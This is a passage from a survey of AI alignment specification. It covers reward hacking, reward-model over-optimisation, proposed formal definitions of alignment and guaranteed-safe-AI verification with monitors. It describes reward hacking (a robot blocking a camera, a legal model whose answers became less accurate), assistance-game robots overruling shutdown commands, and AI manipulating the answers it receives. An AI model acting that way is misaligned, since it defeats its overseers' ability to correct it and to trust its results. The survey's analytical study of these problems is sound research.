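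Unhackability is also a demanding standard. In the example with A, B and C, a robot that maximised the proxy would clean the whole house, which is also best by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since it includes policies that training would probably never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true value than the base policy. If the base policy picks A, B or C at random, its true value is 5/3, so a robot that learns to follow A is not reward hacking.

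The theorem shows that, on a rich set of policies, the true value can fall even when the value of an imperfect proxy rises. It does not predict that training on such a proxy will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can show why the amount of optimisation matters. A model gives one of three answers, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious score. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest reward to the worst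 answer.

If a system draws several answers independently and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, the averages are:

| Answers drawn | Chance of returning the rare answer | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little selection by proxy score helps because it usually replaces a mediocre answer with a good one, but heavy selection keeps favoring the rare answers that the proxy overrates.

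*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the same effect in language models. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and the researchers optimised policies against proxy reward models. They tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence *K*, a measure of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise the result, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to √*K* and then stalled or declined. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was

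> *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), with *d* = √*K*,

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fitted methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem therefore does not depend on using a separate reward model.

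Aouad and colleagues studied how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their idealised model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that no policy can improve on the starting policy by more than

> σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

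where *p* is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further from its starting point therefore stops raising this limit once *K* exceeds what the data can support. The logarithm makes data a costly remedy. When data are the constraint, doubling the limit means multiplying the logarithm by four, which takes roughly 10¹² comparisons where 1,000 sufficed before. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

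The decline also appears when the reward comes from written criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give medical answers. One language model scored the answers against a rubric during training, and a stronger one checked performance on a separate test set every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same test set rose to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16 points.

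Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is not ground truth. A constant bias in that judge could not make its score fall while the other score rose, but errors that grew as the answers changed could. *Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this problem by checking a legal model's answers for accuracy. On 320 test examples, 141 answers that had been right before training were wrong afterwards, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

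Optimising a proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is harmless. Harm arises when the proxy's errors favour behaviour that optimisation can find. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that reward models give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers. It also cites work from 2025 that found that over-optimisation persists when training from human feedback is repeated in rounds.

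Developers can limit over-optimisation by stopping early or by penalising distance from the starting model. This often works, but they need a second, better measure of quality to know when to stop. In most of these experiments, that measure was another model, so the results show the gap between two scores, not the gap between the better score and what people want. Over-optimisation also matters for inner alignment, because a system that pursued an imperfect base objective as far as possible could pass the point where further optimisation lowers actual quality.

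### Pointing at things in the world

A reward function can use only the information it receives, which may not include what people care about. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object, with a reward that depended on what a camera showed. The robot tricked the reward model by positioning itself between the camera and the object.

Any formal goal has to use the variables of some model of the world. In chess this is easy, because the rules define checkmate in terms of the pieces on the board. A household robot might instead plan with a neural network that predicts camera images. Training shapes the network's internal variables to predict well, and nobody has labelled one of them "the object is in the hand". One variable might track whether the object is in the hand, and another whether it looks that way to the camera. The two variables agree whenever the camera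 has a clear view, so examples with a clear view cannot show which one a learned goal refers to. The pointing problem is that a goal written in a model's variables may refer to something other than what people had in mind.

Developers could add a second camera or include examples in which the view is misleading, which helps with the deceptions they think of and can detect. Models trained on human writing also give some reason for optimism, because predicting what people write probably requires representing what they write about. The right variable may therefore already exist in the model, in which case developers would need to find it.

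But people's own concepts can also be too coarse. *The Specification Trap* describes a system trained to be transparent when that meant explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. Nobody had needed to distinguish clear explanations from accurate ones before, so the original specification does not determine which of the two "transparent" requires.

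A correct goal can also fail because the agent's model of its environment wrongly predicts the effects of actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure, by analogy with hackable rewards, as a case where two models of the environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same correct reward. If policies may vary from one time step to the next, this happens for any two models unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal. Restricting the policies to a finite set guarantees that a safe proxy reward exists, but not that a safe alternative model does. The paper also shows that if reversals smaller than some tolerance are ignored, there is a planning horizon within which a model with sufficiently small errors is safe. An agent that plans only a short way ahead can therefore rely on an imperfect model, but a specification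 that covers distant consequences needs a more accurate one.

### Narrow tasks

Narrow tasks are easier to specify, but their specifications are still often wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that counts a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, which found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. Still, the roughly 82 flawed problems in the sample make up 16% of the full benchmark.

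Unlike the specification for removing duplicates, which accepted a useless program, these tests rejected good ones. Training on such tests would penalise correct work and could reward a model for guessing unwritten requirements. Engineers can fix these errors because they can read a rejected program and see that it solves the problem. For a goal such as good long-term advice, people may have no comparable way to tell that the specification has rejected the right answer.

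### Targets that change

A specification that is right today may become wrong as people's views change. Großmann points out that many people now reject views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago. AI systems can also cause such changes, an effect he calls *performative target shift*. For example, if people deal with AI agents every day, they may gradually come to accept more independent AI systems, and would then judge those systems by the new social norms.

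Suppose a listener rates jazz 6 out of 10 and pop 2, but would rate pop 9 if a music service gradually accustomed them to it. The listener's current taste favors continuing to play jazz, while their later taste would favor having made the change. A specification that requires the service to "satisfy the listener's preferences" therefore has to state which preferences count. Counting only current preferences may mean the service never helps anyone discover something new, while counting later ones rewards it for making people easier to please. The specification could instead use the preferences the listener would have had without the service, but nobody can observe those. People also change one another's tastes all the time, often for the better, so the specification has to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, which requires another normative choice.

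*The Specification Trap* combines these difficulties into one argument against fixed specifications. Facts about what people choose do not settle what a system ought to do. Values conflict and have no common scale. And a capable system changes the world until the categories in its specification no longer fit. The paper describes an assistant trained to obtain consent, which at the time meant explicit approval. Users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve actions they would otherwise refuse. The assistant still obtains approval, but it is no longer clear that users consent freely.

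Each difficulty has a partial remedy, but the paper argues that the remedies undermine one another. More data about people's choices might reveal their values, but the data contain the conflicts between those values. Keeping several objectives might accommodate the conflicts, but the meaning of the objectives changes as the system changes the world. New data might capture that change, but people express their preferences in the old concepts. The paper calls a specification closed once it no longer changes in response to the process it governs, and concedes that its argument does not prove that every closed approach must fail.

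The first two premises are less damaging than they appear. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that learning values requires an assumption beyond the data, but developers can state and defend one. Conflicting values rule out a complete and correct ranking, but a specification can permit several defensible choices. The third premise is the strongest. An obvious reply is that fixed words can refer to something that changes. A law that requires employers to pay "the current minimum wage" stays the same when the wage rises. A specification could similarly require a system to do what its principal would currently approve of if they knew the relevant facts.

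The paper answers that updating the content is not enough if the concepts stay fixed, because "approve" and "relevant facts" could split into several meanings, just as "consent" did. Whether fixed specifications can work therefore depends on whether some concepts are stable enough to build on. The paper supports its pessimism with examples, but these do not show that every concept is unstable. They also matter less for a system that runs briefly in a restricted environment, where its effects are less likely to change what words mean.

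The paper's empirical evidence is also inconclusive. It cites a 2025 study in which frontier models with access to tools pursued misaligned objectives far more often than expected from supervised evaluations. This is consistent with the argument, but it could also have happened if the specification was still adequate and the models failed to learn it.

The paper proposes an open specification instead, in which a system's values and the concepts that express them keep developing through interaction with people. It acknowledges that such values could drift or that someone could manipulate them, and that checking them would be at least as hard as checking a closed specification. An open specification would also make a proof of alignment harder to formulate, because the meaning of "aligned" could change after the proof was finished. The paper suggests verifying properties of the process instead,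 such as whether the system remains open to revision. Even proving that would require a formal definition of which revisions count.

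## Formal definitions of alignment that have been proposed

Researchers have nevertheless proposed formal definitions of alignment. Leike's list of requirements for a formal theory, in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, offers a way to test them. In his view, a theory should:

- define the problem precisely, in a way that researchers generally accept
- cover tasks that the principal cannot understand
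- cope with inconsistencies and biases in the preferences people express
- extend to several principals and several AI systems
- settle which parts of a complex system make up an agent, or make the question unnecessary
- probably handle logical uncertainty, embedded agency and inner misalignment
- describe how robust a system is when its inputs follow a probability distribution

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the millionth digit of π before anyone has calculated it. Embedded agency means an agent is part of the world it reasons about. For example, a system that manages a data centre may alter the computer it runs on, whereas a chess program can treat the board as separate from itself.

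Leike thought that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning came closest to such a theory, although it failed most of these tests.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with giving a robot the reward function that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers. A robot that observed people in the morning might come to want coffee for itself. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is also a poor way to learn, because a good teacher would explain the steps and point out the spare supplies. The paper therefore gives the robot a fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and makes learning that reward part of the task.

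Their definition is a game with two players, a human and a robot, which researchers also call an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ
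- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, θ is drawn from the prior and shown only to the human. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Because the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward.

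Suppose a robot could throw away a pile of old papers. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +10 to the owner, and 0.4 to the pile containing something important, in which case throwing it away is worth −20. Asking first subtracts 1 from the payoff because it interrupts the owner, who knows the answer and gives it truthfully.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
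| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first, then act only if the value is +10 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 | 5 |

Asking is best, even though nobody gave the robot a rule about asking, but the advantage depends on how unsure the robot is. If *p* is the probability that the papers are important, throwing them away at once is worth 10 − 30*p* and asking is worth 9 − 10*p*. The robot therefore asks only if *p* is between 0.05 and 0.9. If *p* is lower, it throws the papers away without asking, and if *p* is higher, it leaves them alone.

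The human also has reason to behave differently in the game than when acting alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considers every θ equally likely and assumes the human chooses as if alone would learn only that θ is above one half. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one paperclip and one staple, those two items are worth only 1, but a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50.

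This requires the human and the robot to interpret the signal in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. Real people have not coordinated with their machines in this way.

The main theorem is that every assistance game has an equivalent problem for a single decision-maker who cannot observe everything. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states times the number of reward parameters. The robot can therefore act optimally using the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history. However, the number of actions in the equivalent problem grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan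 and colleagues, 2018) removes an exponential factor from the computational complexity of solving it, and also relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally.

### When the prior omits the true reward

The game assumes realizability, meaning that the true θ is always among the hypotheses the robot considers. This holds in the game because θ is drawn at random from a prior that the robot knows. In practice, programmers have to write down Θ and the prior, and they may leave out what the owner actually wants.

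Suppose the programmers forgot that old papers can be important, so that the robot considers only the values +10 and +2. Throwing the papers away is best under both hypotheses. Asking would lower the value by 1 and could never change the decision, so the robot acts at once, and the owner loses 20. If the owner shouts "stop", the robot can explain the shout only with those two hypotheses. If its model allows for human error, it concludes that the owner is mistaken. If it doesn't, the shout has probability zero under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule yields no answer. Further evidence cannot correct this, because updating cannot raise the weight of a hypothesis that the prior left out.

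*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a robot in an assistance game treats a human's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. Researchers have disagreed about whether this is desirable. The robot can help its owner by overruling a mistaken command if its model is right, but it will overrule a correct command just as confidently if its model is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the reward function remove a robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

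*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which such a robot never stays on when a vigilant human would ask it to shut down. The robot must be able to infer a hidden variable in the model with certainty and to bring about its own shutdown. The human must never request shutdown when it isn't needed, a condition that pressing the switch by accident would break. The robot must also know what the human has observed, which it doesn't if the human notices a fire behind it. Carey recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

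*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a limit on how much adding hypotheses can help when a prior is incomplete. A system has to learn from examples to select good responses, and the true reward could be any member of some class. Suppose there are three prompts with two possible responses each, and the class includes a reward for each of the eight ways to choose one good response per prompt. Examples for the first two prompts then give no information about the third. The paper proves that if a class includes every such combination for arbitrarily large sets of prompts, no finite amount of training data is enough to learn every reward in it. This is a worst-case result, so a system with a good prior might still do well, but anyone relying on that prior again faces the original problem of justifying it.

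An assistance game defines ideal help for a given Θ, prior and reward function, and the theorems describe that ideal and how hard it is to compute. One could then define a robot's policy as aligned if it belongs to an optimal pair, or comes within some margin of one. Two claims would remain informal: that some θ in Θ represents what a real person wants, and that the model of how people act is accurate enough to learn θ from their actions.

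### QACI

A different approach is to write a fixed mathematical goal that refers to the result of someone's careful reflection, without anyone having to know that result in advance. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) describes the research organisation Orthogonal's plan to design a formal goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it, and to build an AI that takes such a goal as input. Orthogonal's main candidate for the goal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval".

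Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal describes an AI that receives a formula for scoring actions between 0 and 1, returns a single action and then halts. The action could be a command for a computer to run, and Leake expects that it would build and launch a better AI. QACI defines the scores as follows:

1. Someone generates a file of random data, several gigabytes long, so that the same data are very unlikely to occur anywhere else.
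2. A person opens the file immediately. If it looks random, as it will, there is nothing to answer. If it contained a question instead, the person would spend about a week on it and save the answer in a second file, with a signature that makes it recognisable.
3. The formula ranges over mathematical models of the universe, each with a starting state and laws, and gives simpler models more weight. Within each model, it searches for the random file.
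4. The formula replaces the random data with a question, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions, and works out how that altered universe would continue. It then looks for the signed answer that comes soonest after the question.
5. The answer can be a scoring function in a formal language. It can also be a formula that puts a new question to the same person in the same week, so that the person can continue earlier work by passing notes along. Many such weeks could run in parallel, in case an accident spoils one of them.
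6. The final score of an action is an average over all the answers, weighted by the probability of each universe and of each place where the formula found the files.

The goal depends on what the person would have written if the file had contained the question. The name includes "counterfactual" because nobody ever actually asks the question.

The third and most technical step is to locate the file in the universe. Suppose the whole universe were the string 0110 1011 0001 and the file were 1011. A short program can find the file by returning the fifth to eighth digits, and a matching program can put 0000 in their place, giving 0110 0000 0001. Another program could return 1011 regardless of the universe, without locating anything. QACI discourages this by giving shorter programs more weight, because a program that contained the actual file, several gigabytes of random data, would be far longer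 than one that specifies its location. The program must also find any data that replaces the file in the same place.

The timing matters because an AI that asked its user questions could manipulate the answers. In QACI, the week comes before anyone launches the AI, so nothing the AI does can change what the person would have written.

Orthogonal wants a goal that would remain safe if a reasoner with unlimited computing power pursued it. This matters to developers who expect AI systems to become far more capable, because heavily optimising an imperfect reward can worsen results. Orthogonal also distrusts goals that refer to concepts in an AI's learned model of the world, because those concepts may change as the AI learns, while the meaning of a purely mathematical expression stays fixed.

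*The formal goal is a pointer* answers the objection that no computer could simulate whole universes by arguing that the formula only has to refer to a person's values, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will work out what those values are anyway. People, too, can often predict what a friend would say without simulating the friend's brain. This makes it plausible that an AI could estimate the scores, but it doesn't show that choosing actions by those estimates is safe. Picking the highest of many estimates favours actions that the AI has overrated, just as heavy selection by a proxy reward does, so a goal that is safe for a perfect reasoner may be unsafe for an imperfect one. A commenter on Leake's post had a related worry that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all, whereas developers would prefer to increase its power gradually.

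QACI also assumes that the formula finds the right files in the right universe. To help it identify our universe, Leake suggests including distinctive data, such as a copy of Wikipedia. Leake describes two ways the search could fail. First, the formula could pick out random places that happen to match, though Leake hopes that averaging over many locations will drown these out. Second, another superintelligence, possibly an alien one, could deliberately produce matching files to supply its own answers. Leake hopes that decision theory and a bargaining rule that resists threats will limit the damage, but lists this among the open problems. A separate risk is that someone could launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week.

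Leake and Persson believe that the formulas in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* fill in most of the critical details. Even a complete formula would only be a definition and would not prove that the results are good. Proving that the highest-scoring action is good would require a formal definition of "good", which Leake hoped to avoid writing by pointing to a person instead. The case for QACI therefore rests on informal trust in that person's judgement. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, a defender of the plan acknowledges that it hands power to whoever answers the questions. If that person wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would pursue the same goal.

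### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI also defines a goal by an idealised computation, but it starts from people's brains rather than one person's answers. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of adult humans. To infer a brain's beliefs and values, the AI first looks for the decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes and describes its behaviour most compactly.

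The requirement that structure match matters because Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerned an observer who sees only behaviour. Their anti-rational agent might work differently inside from a human brain, so information about inner workings could rule out some of the strange descriptions. Whether the remaining description captures what we mean by a person's values is still a philosophical question.

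The discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* gives a reason not to follow QACI in delegating the decision to a chosen person, because even the most virtuous people in history had moral failings that are obvious in hindsight. Ku's proposal originally combined people's values into a ranking of outcomes. In *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, a questioner pointed out that a ranking cannot settle whether to accept the median outcome or gamble on an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed and expected to rank gambles as well as outcomes. The original version also took for granted the categories in which the AI describes the world, so the pointing problem remained.

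### Alignment as agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as agreement among any number of people and AI systems. Unlike the players in an assistance game, they do not have to start from the same prior. The framework is called ⟨*M*, *N*, ε, δ⟩-agreement, where *M* is the number of objectives, *N* is the number of agents, ε is the permitted difference between the agents, and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

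Each objective *j* has a finite set of possible states and a function *f*ⱼ that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents do not know which state is the actual one. Each has its own prior and its own private information, and they exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have reached agreement if, for every objective *j* and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

> Pr(|E*ᵢ*[*f*ⱼ] − E*ₖ*[*f*ⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ,

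where E*ᵢ*[*f*ⱼ] is the score that agent *i* expects after all the messages. Suppose the objective is privacy, and *f*ⱼ measures how well a planned reply protects it. If a user expects a score of 0.70 and an AI expects 0.73, they agree within a margin of 0.05. If a second user expects 0.78, the two users do not agree.

This definition concerns the agents' expectations, so it covers only part of what people usually mean by alignment. The agents could all agree on a score of 0.7 when the true score is 0.1. An AI could also agree that an action is harmful and take it anyway. Nayebi points out that *f*ⱼ can mark whether an action is the best one, in which case the agents agree on what to do, but the definition would still not require the AI to do it.

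Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives lower bounds on how much the agents have to communicate. The most general is

> Ω(*M* *N*² log(1/ε)) bits.

The symbol Ω means that the number of bits is at least some constant times this expression. The bound is for the worst case, meaning that for some objectives, states and priors, no method of communication can use fewer bits, however much computing power the agents have. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound. The factor *N*² is less certain, because the proof in Nayebi's earlier version adds up the bits for every pair of agents, although one message can inform several pairs at once.

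Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should settle on a small set of objectives. The general bound alone doesn't establish this. With ten agents, 1,000 objectives and a margin of 0.01, the bound comes to about 660,000 bits if the constant is 1, or about 83 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows as fast as the number of states. A situation with 100 independent yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and a separate objective for each would require at least that many bits. But a few principles may capture human values across many states, since someone who cares about privacy in one situation usually cares about it in similar ones.

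Two further bounds depend on ν, which measures how much the agents' beliefs would have to change for them to share a prior, and on *D*, the smallest number of states for any objective:

| Restriction on the agents' communication | Lower bound in bits |
|---|---|
| None | Ω(*M* *N*² log(1/ε)) |
| Final beliefs are no further apart than the initial ones | Ω(*M* *N*² (ν + log(1/ε))) |
| Each bit shifts likelihoods by at most a constant factor, and the agents first build a common prior by a particular method | Ω(*M* *N*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε))) |

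The last bound is more worrying for a rich environment, because it includes *D* even when there are only a few objectives. It also assumes particular patterns of private information, so it does not cover every way people and AI systems might communicate.

Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible. Ideal reasoners can reach it with a number of messages at most proportional to *D*, plus a term that depends on the other quantities. For agents with limited computing power, who estimate one another's expectations by sampling, the upper bound on time is exponential in *D*. Nayebi gives an example with two agents, one objective, a common prior and very generous margins of one half. The bound is about 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps if an outside observer must find it hard to tell the agents from ideal reasoners. This is an upper bound for one method, so another might be much faster.

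The sampling method also has a lower bound. If two agents' priors differ only slightly, because they disagree about one very rare state, they need at least on the order of 1/ν samples to detect the difference. In the worst case this is exponential in *D*. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem supports only part of this inference. Limited sampling will miss some rare states, but reward hacking also requires the AI to find one of them and score well there. Strong optimisation makes this more likely, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will happen.

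Nayebi recommends choosing few objectives and concentrating tests on the states where failures would be most dangerous. This practical advice is more modest than the claim of inevitability and easier to defend. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of objectives aimed at keeping an AI open to shutdown and correction.

### Testing the proposals against Leike's list

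No proposal has the general acceptance that Leike asked for. The table compares three of them on most of his other requirements.

| Requirement | Assistance games | QACI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the principal cannot understand | The human sees the state and knows the reward | The person can reflect for many imagined weeks | Agents with limited computing power can still score any state |
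| Inconsistent preferences | One fixed θ | Left to the person's reflection | Agents update rationally |
| Several principals | One human | Possible, with a bargaining rule | Any number |
| What counts as an agent | Assumed | Avoided by locating files | Assumed |
| Logical uncertainty | Not covered | Left to the AI | Covered in part, by agents that estimate |
| Embedded agency | Not covered | Open, so the AI must be isolated | Not covered |

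Assistance games are particularly weak on tasks that the principal cannot understand. Suppose an AI writes a program with a hidden security flaw that its user cannot recognise. This situation never arises in the game, which assumes that the user sees the state of the world and knows its value. QACI gives the person more time to study such a problem, but this helps only if the person eventually understands it.

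Nayebi's framework handles several principals best when they disagree about facts. But two people may agree exactly on what a policy would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The framework could represent their wishes as separate objectives, but someone would then have to decide how to combine them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise left the case of several humans with competing aims for later work.

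Developers who train a model on many people's comparisons combine those people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a standard way of learning rewards behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. The survey notes that near-duplicate answers can distort the result. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B, so A wins by 60 points to 40. If a reworded copy of B is added that everyone likes slightly less than B, the 60 people rank the answers A, B, copy, and the 40 rank them B, copy, A. B now wins by 140 points to 120, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A formal definition of alignment with several principals would have to state whether such a reversal is acceptable.

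All three proposals assume that inner misalignment is absent. The robot in an assistance game maximises the human's reward because the definition of optimal play requires it. Leake assumes an AI that does its best to solve the mathematical problem it receives, and Nayebi assumes agents that report their expectations honestly. To apply any of these definitions to a trained neural network, a developer would first have to show that the network behaves as assumed.

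## Proving safety or corrigibility instead of full alignment

A developer who cannot define alignment could try to prove something narrower, such as that a system never causes a particular kind of harm or never resists shutdown. The specification is then shorter, and in some cases the proof does not depend on the objective the trained network has learned.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

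The world model is necessary because most harm happens after the system has produced its output. Without one, a theorem can only relate inputs to outputs, such as by showing that a water system's controller never sends a command above a set limit. Proving that the command never floods a street also requires a model of the pipes. The world model must cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where its builders are unsure, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

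A system can also fully satisfy a safety specification, unlike most reward functions. A system that maximises water saved can always try to save more, but one required only to ensure that a tank never overflows has nothing more to gain if the tank never overflows. This reduces the optimisation pressure that makes imperfect rewards fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

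| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written conditions for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
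| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. Level 8 requires knowing how much a search has left uncovered when it stops after a finite time. Level 9 requires a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure. The highest level for specifications amounts to a full account of human values, but the approach is meant to be useful at much lower levels.

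### From specification to certificate

Engineers already write safety specifications for many controllers, for instance that a drone stays within a safe region. As a simple example, suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. If *x* is the water level in metres, *u* the amount the pump adds in the next hour and *d* the amount the town uses, the world model is

> next level = *x* + *u* − *d*,

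where the pump can add between 0 and 2 metres and the town uses between 0 and 1. The model gives no probabilities for *d*, so a proof has to cover every value in that range. The safety specification is that the level is always between 2 and 10 metres.

The system meets this specification if the tank starts within the limits and the controller, at every level *x* within them, chooses *u* so that

> 3 − *x* ≤ *u* ≤ 10 − *x*.

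The left-hand inequality keeps the next level at 2 or above even if the town uses a full metre, and the right-hand one keeps it at 10 or below even if the town uses nothing. So if the level is within the limits at one step, it is also within them at the next, and by induction the tank stays within them forever.

Engineers call the evidence for such a conclusion a *certificate*. A common kind is a barrier function, which here could be *B*(*x*) = |*x* − 6| − 4. It is at most 0 at every safe level and positive at every unsafe one, so the tank is safe if no single hour can take *B* from 0 or below to above 0. Finding a barrier function is harder when the state has more variables. A drone flying fast towards a wall may still be in the safe region but already unable to stop in time, so its barrier function has to depend on speed as well as position. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of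 a British research programme, describes training neural networks to serve as certificates. As with proofs, checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one.

If the pump controller is a neural network, someone could prove in advance that its output satisfies the inequalities at every safe level. Alternatively, a short program could replace any forbidden output with the nearest permitted value. At a level of 2.4 metres, for example, it would raise any output below 0.6 to 0.6. Dalrymple and colleagues allow both methods, and neither requires anyone to understand how the network works.

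### When the world model is wrong

The proof about the tank assumes that the town never uses more than a metre an hour. Suppose the level is 4 metres and the pump is off, which the inequalities permit, when a burst pipe drains 3 metres in an hour. The level falls to 1 metre, even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and having a trustworthy backup ready to take over. If a smaller leak raised the loss to 1.5 metres an hour, the level would fall from 4 metres to 2.5. A monitor would detect that the loss had exceeded the model's limit, and the backup could run the pump at full power while the tank was still safe. Monitoring and a backup do not help with the burst pipe, because the damage is done within one step.

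They also suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 per hour, that is about 98% for a day but less than 0.02% for a year. Developers could therefore deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before letting it continue. They would still have to estimate ε from evidence, since the proof does not provide it.

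A more basic objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer as far as it goes, because a reviewer can ask where the figure of 1 metre came from, which isn't possible for an assumption hidden in training data. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system might predict the world well using a model that nobody can audit.

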